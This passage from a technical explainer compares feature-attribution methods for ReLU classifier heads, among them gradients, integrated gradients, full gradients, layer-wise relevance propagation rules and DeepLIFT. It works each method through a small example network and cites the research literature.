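| $a_1 \to h_2 \to z$ | 1 × −1 = −1 | 2 | −2 |
| $a_2 \to h_2 \to z$ | 1 × −1 = −1 | 1 | −1 |
| bias of $h_2 \to z$ | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The contributions add up to the score of 1. For a head with two hidden layers, the general form is

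$$z_c = \sum_{i,j,k} w^{(3)}_{c,k}\,g_k\,w^{(2)}_{k,j}\,g_j\,w^{(1)}_{j,i}\,a_i \;+\; \text{the paths that start at a bias},$$

where $g_j$ and $g_k$ are 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones. This way of writing a ReLU network is fairly old. *Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon* (2022) finds it in papers from 2015 and 2016, which used it to study training. The link to gradients is simple: as *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) notes, the derivative with respect to an input is the sum of the weights of all active paths that start there.

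The table shows which hidden units the evidence passed through, which no heat map does, but it doesn't scale. VGG-16's head has 25,088 × 4,096 × 4,096 paths from its input features to each class, or about 421 billion. Even if only one hidden unit in ten were active in each layer, more than four billion would remain.

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from the score and selects the hidden units that raise the chosen class most compared with the other classes. In the paper's worked example, an input with a value of 4 adds 4 to the score through one hidden unit and subtracts 4 through another, so its effective weight is zero. The method keeps only the supporting unit and therefore presents the input as evidence for the class.

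This explanation is more consistent, as Lim and colleagues say, but only because it leaves out the unit with the conflicting contribution. The selected path and the constant term add up to 4, not 3.

Large opposing contributions can reflect a real conflict in the evidence, but they can also be an accident of how training set the weights. Suppose we add two copies of $h_1$ to the small network, one with an output weight of +100 and the other with −100. The copies cancel for every input, so the network computes the same function as before, but the table now contains contributions of +200, −100, −200 and +100.

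### Sensitivity and contribution

The plain gradient, here 2 and −4, measures sensitivity, which is how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes the usual way to turn it into a picture, which is to take the absolute value of the gradient at every pixel and keep the largest of the three colour channels. Bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most, but they did not necessarily contribute to it. A feature that is absent from the image, with an activation of zero, can have a very large gradient.

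We multiply each gradient by its activation to get contributions. HiResCAM does the same and then sums over the feature maps. In the small network, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and −4 × 1 = −4, which add up to 0. The score is 1, and the difference comes from the bias path in the last row of the table. A user who saw only the products would think that the two features cancel exactly and would not know why the score is positive.

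Without biases, the products of each input and its gradient add up to the score. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) shows this for a linear classifier of handwritten digits trained with all biases at zero. Nearly all the pixels of a 3 counted towards the class "3", and most pixels of a 6 counted against the class "1".

It matters which output we differentiate. For the probability $p_c$, the gradient is

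$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_i} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_i} - \sum_m p_m\frac{\partial z_m}{\partial a_i}\Big),$$

and this shrinks towards zero as $p_c$ approaches 1. The more certain the network is, the less there is to see. Grabska-Barwińska recounts that researchers switched to logits for this reason. The gradient of a logit doesn't fade in this way, and subtracting a rival class's gradient works here as it does for class activation maps.

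### Saturation and larger changes

Removing the first feature lowers the score by 1, not by the 4 that its contribution suggests. With $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 1$, both hidden units output zero and so does the network, whereas the linear formula predicts −3. If we remove the second feature instead, both units stay on and the score rises from 1 to 5, as the formula predicts. We can't tell from the gradient alone which of these predictions is correct.

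The best-known version of the problem is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the one-unit network

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ grows from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero, even though $x$ is the only input and the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

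In this dense-layer example, the hidden unit lowers the class score until the feature appears and turns the unit off. All the unit's paths then disappear from the table, so the table no longer shows the feature's effect. I expect this to be common in trained heads, because training can naturally produce units that suppress a class, but the example only shows that it can happen.

### Integrated gradients

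Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to follow the score all the way from a baseline to the actual input, instead of looking only at the end. Take the straight line $a(t) = a' + t(a - a')$, which starts at the baseline $a'$ when $t = 0$ and reaches the input when $t = 1$. By the chain rule, the score changes along it at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,z_c(a(t)) = \sum_i (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_i}(a(t)).$$

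Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $z_c(a) - z_c(a')$. The right side splits into one term per feature, and these terms are the integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (a_i - a_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_i}\big(a' + t(a - a')\big)\,dt.$$

Completeness therefore holds automatically. In a ReLU head, the gradient is constant within each region, so the integral is an average of the regions' effective weights, each weighted by the fraction of the line inside that region.

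For the small network and a baseline of zero, the line is $(2t, t)$. The unit $h_1$ is active from the start, and $h_2$ switches on when $3t > 1$. Along the first third of the line the gradient is (3, −3), and along the rest it is (2, −4). This gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\big(\tfrac13\cdot 3 + \tfrac23\cdot 2\big) = \tfrac{14}{3},\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 1\big(\tfrac13\cdot(-3) + \tfrac23\cdot(-4)\big) = -\tfrac{11}{3},$$

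and the two add up to 1, the score. Compared with the products 4 and −4, the bias share of 1 has gone to the features, 2/3 to the first and 1/3 to the second, because the first does twice as much to switch $h_2$ on.

Integrated gradients also handles saturation. In the one-unit network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and zero afterwards, so its average is ½ and $x$ gets 2 × ½ = 1. In the one-cell head of the previous section, integrated gradients gives −3 to the activation that lowered the score by 3, whereas HiResCAM gave it +3.

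Software replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. With ten steps, the attributions for the small network are 4.6 and −3.7, which add up to 0.9. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise users to check the sum of the attributions and add steps if it is off. Explaining the head alone takes little compute, since only the dense layers have to run again.

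The extra steps are unnecessary in a network without biases. Scaling the input of such a network by $t$ scales every hidden unit by $t$, so no unit turns on or off between zero and the input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that integrated gradients from a zero baseline then equals gradient times activation. It recommends removing the biases from ordinary architectures to take advantage of this, and describes the resulting loss of accuracy in its two application domains as surprisingly minor.

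### What the axioms settle

Any path from the baseline to the input would give attributions with the right sum, so Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line with axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their scores differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. A feature that does not affect the function's output must get zero. Two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions, and the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks must be the weighted sum of their attributions. By a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, only methods that integrate along paths satisfy these axioms and completeness. Among single paths, only the straight line always treats interchangeable features alike, though averages over many paths, such as Shapley values, can do so too.

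The original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients do not hold as stated. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite published counterexamples and give four repaired sets of axioms. Within a class of attribution methods, integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies each set. These results do not settle whether the axioms capture what a user wants to know.

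The axiom about equal functions ensures that the two cancelling copies of $h_1$ don't affect integrated gradients. But a method that depends only on the function can't show which hidden units in the head contributed to the score. That requires an extension such as conductance.

### Which baseline, and which layer?

Integrated gradients change with the baseline, as the attributions for fur and wheels did in the toy classifier. With a baseline activation of 1 for both features, the baseline score is −1. The line from (1, 1) to (2, 1) stays inside one region, where the gradient is (2, −4), so the first feature's attribution is 2 and the second's is 0 instead of −11/3.

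For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. A score near zero is not enough, because an image of a microscope with a carefully designed perturbation can also score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly describe the microscope. However, a black baseline makes the factor $a_i - a_i'$ zero for every pixel that is black in the photograph. Those pixels get zero attribution whatever the network does with them, so the fur of a black cat can never count as evidence for "cat".

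Zero is a more natural baseline at the head's input, because activations after a ReLU are never negative and zero means that the kernel detected nothing. Even so, a block of 25,088 zeros is probably unlike any input the head received in training. It isn't equivalent to a black image either, because the biases in the convolutional layers can produce nonzero activations from one.

What an attribution explains depends on the layer it is computed for. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to the pixels of retinal photographs and found that the edges of lesions raised the score for the predicted severity grade while the interiors lowered it. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary, which may well be right. But pixel attributions cover the convolutional layers and the head together, so they can't show whether the interior weakened a useful feature map or activated one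 that lowers the grade's score through the head. Attributions for the features that enter the head would separate the two cases.

As an image brightens steadily from black, its feature maps generally do not grow in proportion, so a straight path between images becomes a bent path between feature maps.

Some evidence suggests that late layers also give better results in practice. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compared attributions from the input and from the final layer of ResNet-18 by deleting the highest-ranked pixels first. With most methods at the final layer, the prediction flipped after the first deletion, which the paper interprets as greater faithfulness. But part of the effect may come from the final layer's coarser maps, because deleting their highest-ranked pixels tends to remove whole blobs of the image rather than scattered pixels.

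### Where do the biases go?

Integrated gradients spreads the effect of the hidden biases over the features. One can also report it separately. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, treat every bias as one more input and show that, for a ReLU network,

$$z_c = \sum_i a_i\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_i} + \sum_n b_n\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial b_n},$$

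where $n$ runs over all the biases. In the small network the full gradients are 4, −4 and +1, with the last belonging to $h_2$. They add up to the score without any baseline. In the saturation example, however, they assign the whole output to the constant 1 and nothing to $x$, where integrated gradients assigns everything to $x$. Both sums are correct. Full gradients list the terms that the network adds up for this input, and integrated gradients account for the change since the baseline.

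Gradient maps and integrated gradients of the logits don't depend on the output layer's biases. Raising the truck class's output bias by 10 may well make the network classify photographs of cats as trucks, but it changes neither the gradients of the logits nor their differences from a baseline score, so the maps for all classes stay the same. A full account of the decision has to mention this bias, even if it arguably doesn't belong in a heat map because a constant preference for trucks is not evidence from the image.

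Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that an attribution map can't in general both be complete and depend only on the linear function that applies to the input. A linear function of $D$ features has $D + 1$ parameters, but a map has only $D$ numbers. Integrated gradients lacks the second property. The inputs (2, 1) and (4, 2) lie in the same region of the small network and have the same effective weights, but the first feature's attribution per unit of activation is 7/3 at (2, 1) and 13/6 at (4, 2), because the lines from the baseline to the two inputs have different shares of their length in the other region.

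Srinivas and Fleuret defined FullGrad to turn full gradients into a picture. It takes the absolute values of the input term and the bias terms from all the convolutional layers, rescales them to a common range, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. FullGrad leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers because they have no position in the image. In VGG-16, this omits 8,193 biases for each class. The gradients it uses still pass through the fully connected layers.

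How much this matters depends on the network. Grabska-Barwińska set all the biases to zero in over 20 ImageNet classifiers. VGG-16 lost no more than 1% of its performance, but most of the modern networks, which use batch normalisation (a step that rescales and shifts activations between layers), stopped working. For a photograph of a gazelle, ResNet-50 gave a score of 18.3, but in many of its layers gradient times activation summed to a negative number, and the biases made up the difference. This is a serious concern for pixel-level maps of ResNet-50 but not for its head, because the only bias from the pooled features onwards is $b_c$, and gradient times activation gives the rest of the logit exactly.

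She also trained a ResNet-50 without biases, which recovered more than 99% of the original performance. Its signed attribution maps were more accurate, but the best unsigned maps hardly improved. She concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. That seems right for locating the gazelle, but explaining where the 18.3 came from requires the biases.

### Gradient methods in 2025 and 2026

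Recent work still builds on gradients, mostly by trying to make them less noisy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) starts from the same effective linear map as this section. With ReLU and max pooling, that map is identical to the gradient, so the noise in gradient pictures comes from the hard switches, not from approximation error. A tiny change in the image can add or remove whole groups of paths.

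Their remedy softens the switches only in the backward pass, so the network's predictions don't change. An active unit close to its threshold counts for less than 1, and an inactive one close to it counts for more than 0. They replaced gradients with this softened version in four existing methods and tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, VGG-11 and a transformer. The average result improved in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localisation.

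Softened contributions no longer add up exactly to the score. If we soften the small network's switches with a normal distribution of width 1, they become 0.84 for $h_1$ and 0.98 for $h_2$. The contributions are then 3.1 and −3.5, and the bias share is 1.0, which gives a total of about 0.6 instead of 1. A softened map does not show the calculation that produced the score, but it describes the network's typical behaviour near the image, which may be more useful than the exact terms.

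Other researchers keep integrated gradients but replace its straight-line path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results as good as or better than existing methods on ResNet-18, VGG-16 and InceptionV3. Such rankings deserve some caution, because *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared variants on six architectures and found that their fidelity scores overlapped substantially from image to image. The paper traces this overlap to the metrics, which use only the order of the attributions, not their size. Such metrics would give attributions of 14/3 and −11/3 the same score as 400 and −300.

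## How do relevance propagation and DeepLIFT divide the score?

A dense unit adds up contributions from its inputs. If we know how much of the class score the unit accounts for, we can divide that amount among its inputs and then repeat the step one layer down. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) builds a family of methods on this idea, called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The amount it sends back at each step is called relevance. DeepLIFT works in a similar way but divides the difference between the score for the image and the score for a reference input.

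### The basic rule

Let $q_{j,i} = w_{j,i}a_i$ be the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$, and $s_j = b_j + \sum_i q_{j,i}$ the unit's sum before the ReLU. LRP starts at the output and sets the relevance of the chosen class equal to its logit. Every unit then passes its relevance $R_j$ to its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{q_{j,i}}{s_j}\,R_j,\qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

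In the small network of the previous section, the score is $3h_1 - h_2 = 3 - 2 = 1$, so $h_1$ gets a relevance of 3 and $h_2$ gets −2. The sum in $h_1$ is 2 − 1, so its relevance is divided into +6 for the first feature and −3 for the second. The sum in $h_2$ is 2 + 1 − 1, so its relevance is divided into −2 for the first feature, −1 for the second and +1 for the bias. In total, the first feature gets 4, the second gets −4 and the bias gets 1.

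Gradient times activation gave the same numbers, as it always does in a ReLU head. For an active unit, the ratio $R_j/s_j$ equals the gradient of the score with respect to that unit's activation. This is true at the output, where the ratio is 1, and the rule preserves this equality at each layer below. So the basic rule also has the saturation problem.

Bach and colleagues require the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, a property they call conservation. Their basic rule satisfies it only if the total includes the relevance assigned to the biases, because the inputs of unit $j$ receive $R_j(1 - b_j/s_j)$ and the bias receives the rest. They add that one can redistribute the bias's share over the inputs if necessary. In the small network, dividing this share equally would give 4.5 and −3.5, and dividing it in proportion to the contributions would give 14/3 and −11/3.

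One of their test networks had no convolutional layers. It classified handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 400 units each and was right 98.25% of the time. Its units used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU, and the rule still works there because it needs no derivatives. When they explained the score of a wrong class, the relevance was often strongly positive where the digit overlapped with the usual shape of that class, so the maps did depend on the class.

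### Rules for small sums and negative contributions

If a unit's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $s_j$ is close to zero and the fractions $q_{j,i}/s_j$ become huge. The epsilon rule adds a small constant that pushes the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{q_{j,i}}{s_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_j)}\,R_j.$$

Negative contributions keep their sign and biases still receive a share, but the constant ε now also absorbs some relevance. The features in the small network get 3.91 and −3.93 with ε = 0.01, but 0.83 and −1.08 with ε = 1, which exaggerates the difference between their magnitudes. The constant absorbs a larger fraction of the relevance from units with small sums, so a large ε filters out weakly active units.

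The alpha-beta rule avoids small denominators by treating the two signs separately. In the form that most later papers use, it is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{q^+_{j,i}}{s^+_j} - \beta\,\frac{q^-_{j,i}}{s^-_j}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,$$

where $s^+_j$ is the sum of the positive contributions, including a positive bias, and $s^-_j$ is the sum of the negative ones. (Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1.) The user sets the balance between evidence for and against. With α = 2 and β = 1, the usual choice for maps with both signs, the small network's features get 8/3 and −8/3, and the bias gets 1.

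With α = 1 and β = 0, and with the biases left out, this becomes the z-plus rule:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{q^+_{j,i}}{\sum_{i'} q^+_{j,i'}}\,R_j.$$

Only inputs that raise the unit's sum receive a share. In the small network, $h_1$ is the only hidden unit that raises the score, so it receives the full 1. All of this goes to the first feature, the only one that raises $h_1$. The second feature receives 0, although removing it would raise the score from 1 to 5. The shares add up to the score, but the explanation omits the second feature's evidence against the class.

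The gamma rule is a compromise. It multiplies the positive weights by $1 + \gamma$ and leaves the negative ones unchanged. In the form that *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) gives, with the bias left out of the denominator,

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,(w_{j,i} + \gamma w^+_{j,i})}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{j,i'} + \gamma w^+_{j,i'})}\,R_j.$$

With γ = 0 the features get 14/3 and −11/3, and with γ = 1 they get 5/3 and −2/3. As γ grows without limit, the values approach the z-plus result of 1 and 0. Increasing γ therefore reduces the evidence against the class gradually rather than removing it all at once.

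One argument for suppressing it is that two nearly identical images should arguably have nearly identical explanations, and z-plus comes closer to that than gradient times activation. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares explanations of a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. Gradient times activation gives the entire output to the larger input, so a tiny change that reverses their order moves all the relevance from one to the other. With z-plus, inputs of 2 and 1 get 1.5 and 0.5, and the shares smoothly approach equality as the inputs do.

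### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules began as heuristics. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to derive them from a Taylor expansion. This approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there plus the gradient times the distance from that point. If the function is zero at the chosen point, which they call a root point, only the gradient term remains. That term is a sum with one part per input, and those parts are the relevances.

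A suitable root point near the image is hard to find for a whole network, so Montavon and colleagues expand one unit at a time. The unit $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$ is a convenient example because every point with $a_1 = a_2$ is a root. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the input (2, 1) gives an activation of 1.

| Root point | Rule | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | basic | 2 | −1 |
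| (1, 1) | z-plus | 1 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | w² | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three divisions add up to 1. A root point is in effect a baseline for a single unit. The z-plus rule comes from a root that keeps the inputs with negative weights unchanged and shrinks the others until the unit switches off. The w² rule uses the nearest root and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. It assigns +0.5 to the second feature despite its negative weight, because that feature is weaker in the image than at the root.

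Montavon and colleagues choose the rule by the values that a layer's inputs can take. They recommend z-plus for activations that follow a ReLU, w² for unbounded inputs, and the z-B rule for pixels, which have a minimum and a maximum. They tested pixel rules on a network that had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The z-B maps covered the target digit and conserved the score, while expanding the whole function at its nearest root lost much of the score.

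To continue below the top layer, the derivation treats a unit's relevance as its activation times a positive constant. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* defends this by arguing that one activation affects the supposed constant only through two nested sums, which dilute its influence. That is plausible in a layer with thousands of units, but it fails in the small network. Under z-plus, $h_1$ receives the whole score $3h_1 - h_2$, so the supposed constant is $3 - h_2/h_1$. It equals 1 for the actual input but would double if $h_1$ doubled and $h_2$ stayed the same.

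Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, found more serious problems. For a ReLU network, the expansion is valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, and they proved that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the permitted region. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root, so it offers no advantage over the gradient. If the root points move with the input, the theory can justify any explanation.

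They also computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten units. None of the four rules they tried kept all its root points in the right region. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input.

Forcing the biases to be zero or negative, which Montavon and colleagues proposed so that the origin would be a root, does not help either. For example, the unit $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$ is zero at the origin, but its gradient there is also zero, so the origin lies in a different region from any input that activates the unit.

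An untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it can't show how inaccurate the rules are in a trained classifier. I think the criticism is right about the derivation, but the rules are still reasonable heuristics that need testing, as Bach and colleagues treated them.

### Different rules for the dense and convolutional layers

Most users combine several rules in one network. They usually apply the epsilon rule or the basic rule to the fully connected layers, and an alpha-beta, z-plus or gamma rule to the convolutional layers. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) recommended such a combination. According to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), the aim is to combine the strengths of both kinds of rule while limiting their weaknesses.

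*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) notes that using the basic rule throughout a network usually produces a noisy explanation, so people generally use it only in the upper layers. The z-plus rule can give nearly the same explanation for different classes. All its shares are positive, and after many layers of dividing and adding them, the result hardly depends on which class's score was propagated. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports that LRP maps for AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were almost identical for different target classes, even randomly chosen ones.

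The head separates the evidence for one class from the evidence for another, so it makes sense to keep negative contributions there. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the composite's maps change with the explained class, which is an improvement over using z-plus in every layer.

In the small network, the basic rule in the head gives the two features 4 and −4. If those features came from convolutional layers, the z-plus rule would then spread each amount over the pixels that produced the feature. Its shares are never negative, so the convolutional layers would determine which pixels receive the 4 and the −4 but couldn't change their signs.

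With ε at zero, the composite's relevance at the last convolutional layer is the gradient times the activation, and HiResCAM sums the same products in each cell. The composite is therefore as exact as HiResCAM for a head with one dense layer and can mislead in the same way with several. In the one-cell head where HiResCAM fails, the basic rule also gives +3 instead of −3.

Sixt and Landgraf also point out that below the head, z-plus still produces a fixed picture, which the relevance from the head only rescales. If the last feature maps have 8×8 cells, changing the class can brighten or darken the region under each cell but hardly alters the fine detail within it. A sharp outline in a composite map is therefore not evidence that the network used that outline for this class.

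Papers differ in which rules they use for each layer. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses epsilon near the output, gamma in the middle and z-B near the input. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets ε = 1 in the dense layer of its tissue classifiers and applies alpha-beta rules to the convolutional layers. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) lists composites with epsilon in the dense layers and either z-plus or α = 2, β = 1 in the convolutional ones. It also lists a custom composite that uses z-plus in the dense layers as well. In the toy classifier from the start, where fur adds 2.0 to the cat logit and wheels subtract 0.5, z-plus in the dense layer would give fur 1.5 and wheels 0.

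In a 2019 guide quoted by Sixt and Landgraf, Montavon and others advise users to choose by inspecting the network's layers and asking people which kind of explanation they find most understandable. This is sensible advice for designing a display, but as the LEGO study showed, an explanation that people prefer may not be faithful. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* suggests the more objective test of removing the most relevant pixels and seeing how fast the score falls.

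The same paper recommends networks with few fully connected layers, because LRP tends to spread relevance over too many units in those layers. Whichever LRP rule is used, each unit in VGG-16's first dense layer is connected to all 25,088 of the layer's inputs, and an active unit divides its relevance among all the nonzero ones. A unit with a 3×3 kernel passes relevance only to its immediate neighbourhood.

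### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which uses a reference input as the baseline. DeepLIFT runs the reference through the network, records every unit's activation, and explains how the activations for the actual input differ from these. The contributions must add up to the difference in score between the actual input and the reference, which is the same requirement as completeness.

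In a linear layer, an input's contribution is its weight times its change from the reference. For a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the gradient with the ratio of two changes:

$$m_j = \frac{h_j - h_j^0}{s_j - s_j^0},$$

where the superscript 0 marks the values for the reference. The method multiplies weights and ratios along each path, just as backpropagation multiplies weights and gradients.

With a reference of zero, the sum in $h_1$ rises from 0 to 1 and so does its activation, which gives a ratio of 1. The sum in $h_2$ rises from −1 to 2, but its activation only from 0 to 2, because the first third of the rise had no effect. Its ratio is 2/3. The attributions are

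$$2\,\big(3\cdot 1 - 1\cdot\tfrac23\big) = \tfrac{14}{3}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\,\big(3\cdot(-1) - 1\cdot\tfrac23\big) = -\tfrac{11}{3}.$$

The contributions add up to 1, and the bias gets nothing. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) says that Rescale with a zero reference gives the same result as gradient times input and the simple LRP rule. The small network shows that the match requires zero biases, since its results differ from 4 and −4 only because of the bias of −1 in $h_2$.

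Shrikumar and colleagues consider this treatment of biases an advantage. For example, suppose a single ReLU has a weight of 1 and a bias of −10. When the input is just below 10, gradient times input assigns it zero. When the input is just above 10, the method assigns about +10 to the input and −10 to the bias, although the output has barely changed. Rescale gives the input only the small amount by which the output rose. It also handles the saturation example correctly, giving $x$ the full change of 1, whereas the basic LRP rule gives it nothing.

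Integrated gradients also produced 14/3 and −11/3. In a head with one hidden layer, the two methods give the same result if they use the same baseline. On the straight path, each unit's sum changes at a constant rate, so its average gradient equals the Rescale ratio. With two hidden layers, as in VGG-16, the results can differ because the sums in the second layer no longer change at a constant rate. Rescale requires much less computation because it needs only one backward pass.

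### When one feature cancels another

Rescale applies the same ratio to a unit's positive and negative contributions, and this can hide a feature completely. Shrikumar and colleagues use the function

$$\min(a_1, a_2) = a_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2),$$

which acts like a soft AND, since the output is high only if both features are present. For inputs of 2 and 1, Rescale gives the first feature 2 − 2 = 0 and the second feature 1. Yet without the first feature the output would be zero. Integrated gradients and gradient times input give the same misleading answer.

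Their RevealCancel rule looks at the positive contributions $\Delta s^+$ and the negative contributions $\Delta s^-$ separately. It measures what the positive ones do on their own, then what they do once the negative ones are in place, and takes the average. With $f$ for the ReLU,

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(s^0 + \Delta s^+) - f(s^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(s^0 + \Delta s^- + \Delta s^+) - f(s^0 + \Delta s^-)\big],$$

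and $\Delta h^-$ has the same form with the signs exchanged. For the minimum of 2 and 1, both features now get 0.5.

In the small network, the first feature adds 2 to the sum in $h_1$ and the second subtracts 1. On its own, the +2 raises $h_1$ by 2. After the −1, it raises $h_1$ by only 1, because the first unit only brings the sum up to the threshold. The first feature's share is the average, 1.5, which leaves −0.5 for the second. Nothing cancels in $h_2$, so its shares stay at 4/3 and 2/3. The attributions become 3 × 1.5 − 4/3 = 19/6 for the first feature and 3 × (−0.5) − 2/3 = −13/6 for the second.

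Shrikumar and colleagues present the rule as a fast approximation to Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features can be added. Two features can be added in two orders. If the first feature is added first, the score rises from 0 to 5 and then falls to 1. If the second is added first, the score stays at 0 and then rises to 1. The first feature's effects are therefore 5 and 1, and the second's are −4 and 0, so the exact Shapley values are 3 and −2. RevealCancel gives close values of 3.17 and −2.17.

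They tested the rules on a digit classifier with two convolutional layers, a dense layer and an output layer. They erased up to 157 of the 784 pixels in each of 1,000 images of a digit, choosing the pixels whose attributions most favoured the original digit over a target digit. They then measured how far the scores shifted towards the target. RevealCancel did better than the other backward methods, and replacing it with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so saturation was probably not much of a problem in this network.

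A second test is more informative about the fully connected layers, though it used DNA sequences rather than images. Shrikumar and colleagues inserted two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, into random sequences of 200 letters and trained a convolutional network on tasks that included detecting whether both were present. In sequences that contained both, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the dense layer fixed this. Also using it in the convolutional layers only added noise, probably because it passes importance to inputs of convolutional units that never fired.

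So DeepLIFT also ended up with one rule for the dense layer and another for the convolutions. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the mean contribution over all classes from each class's contribution, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. They leave the choice of reference to the user. For DNA, they got sensible results with either the average letter frequencies or several shuffled copies of the sequence.

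### Many divisions of the same total

The table shows the results for the small network. The last column shows how much of the score the rule assigns to the bias or loses because of the constant ε.

| Method | First feature | Second feature | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| LRP, epsilon rule (ε = 1) | 0.83 | −1.08 | 1.25 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 2.67 | −2.67 | 1 |
| LRP, gamma rule (γ = 1) | 1.67 | −0.67 | 0 |
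| LRP, z-plus rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 4.67 | −3.67 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 3.17 | −2.17 | 0 |

Every row adds up to the score of 1, but the second feature's share ranges from 0 to −4, so conserving the total does not determine a unique division. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. They give an example of a bad one, which divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the toy cat classifier, it would give fur 1.2 and wheels 0.3, so the wheels would count as evidence for a cat.

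Some of the differences in the table arise because the rules measure different things. The basic rule and Rescale differ in the same way as full gradients and integrated gradients, and z-plus shows only supporting evidence. Users can therefore choose a rule based on what they want to measure.

Other differences can't be justified this way. If we again add two copies of $h_1$, with output weights of +100 and −100, the copies cancel and the basic rule still gives 4 and −4. But with α = 2 and β = 1, the features' shares change from 2.67 and −2.67 to about 2.01 and −1.03. The copy weighted −100 makes up most of the negative sum, so $h_2$ loses most of its relevance. This rule therefore violates the axiom that networks computing the same function must get the same attributions, and its results depend partly on how training happened to arrange the weights.

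### LRP in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose new propagation rules. For example, *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) presents a variant of LRP as more robust. More often, recent papers use LRP as one part of a larger project. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) covers it among methods for finding classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons. *LLEXICORP* (2025) builds on concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP that sends relevance only through chosen feature maps.

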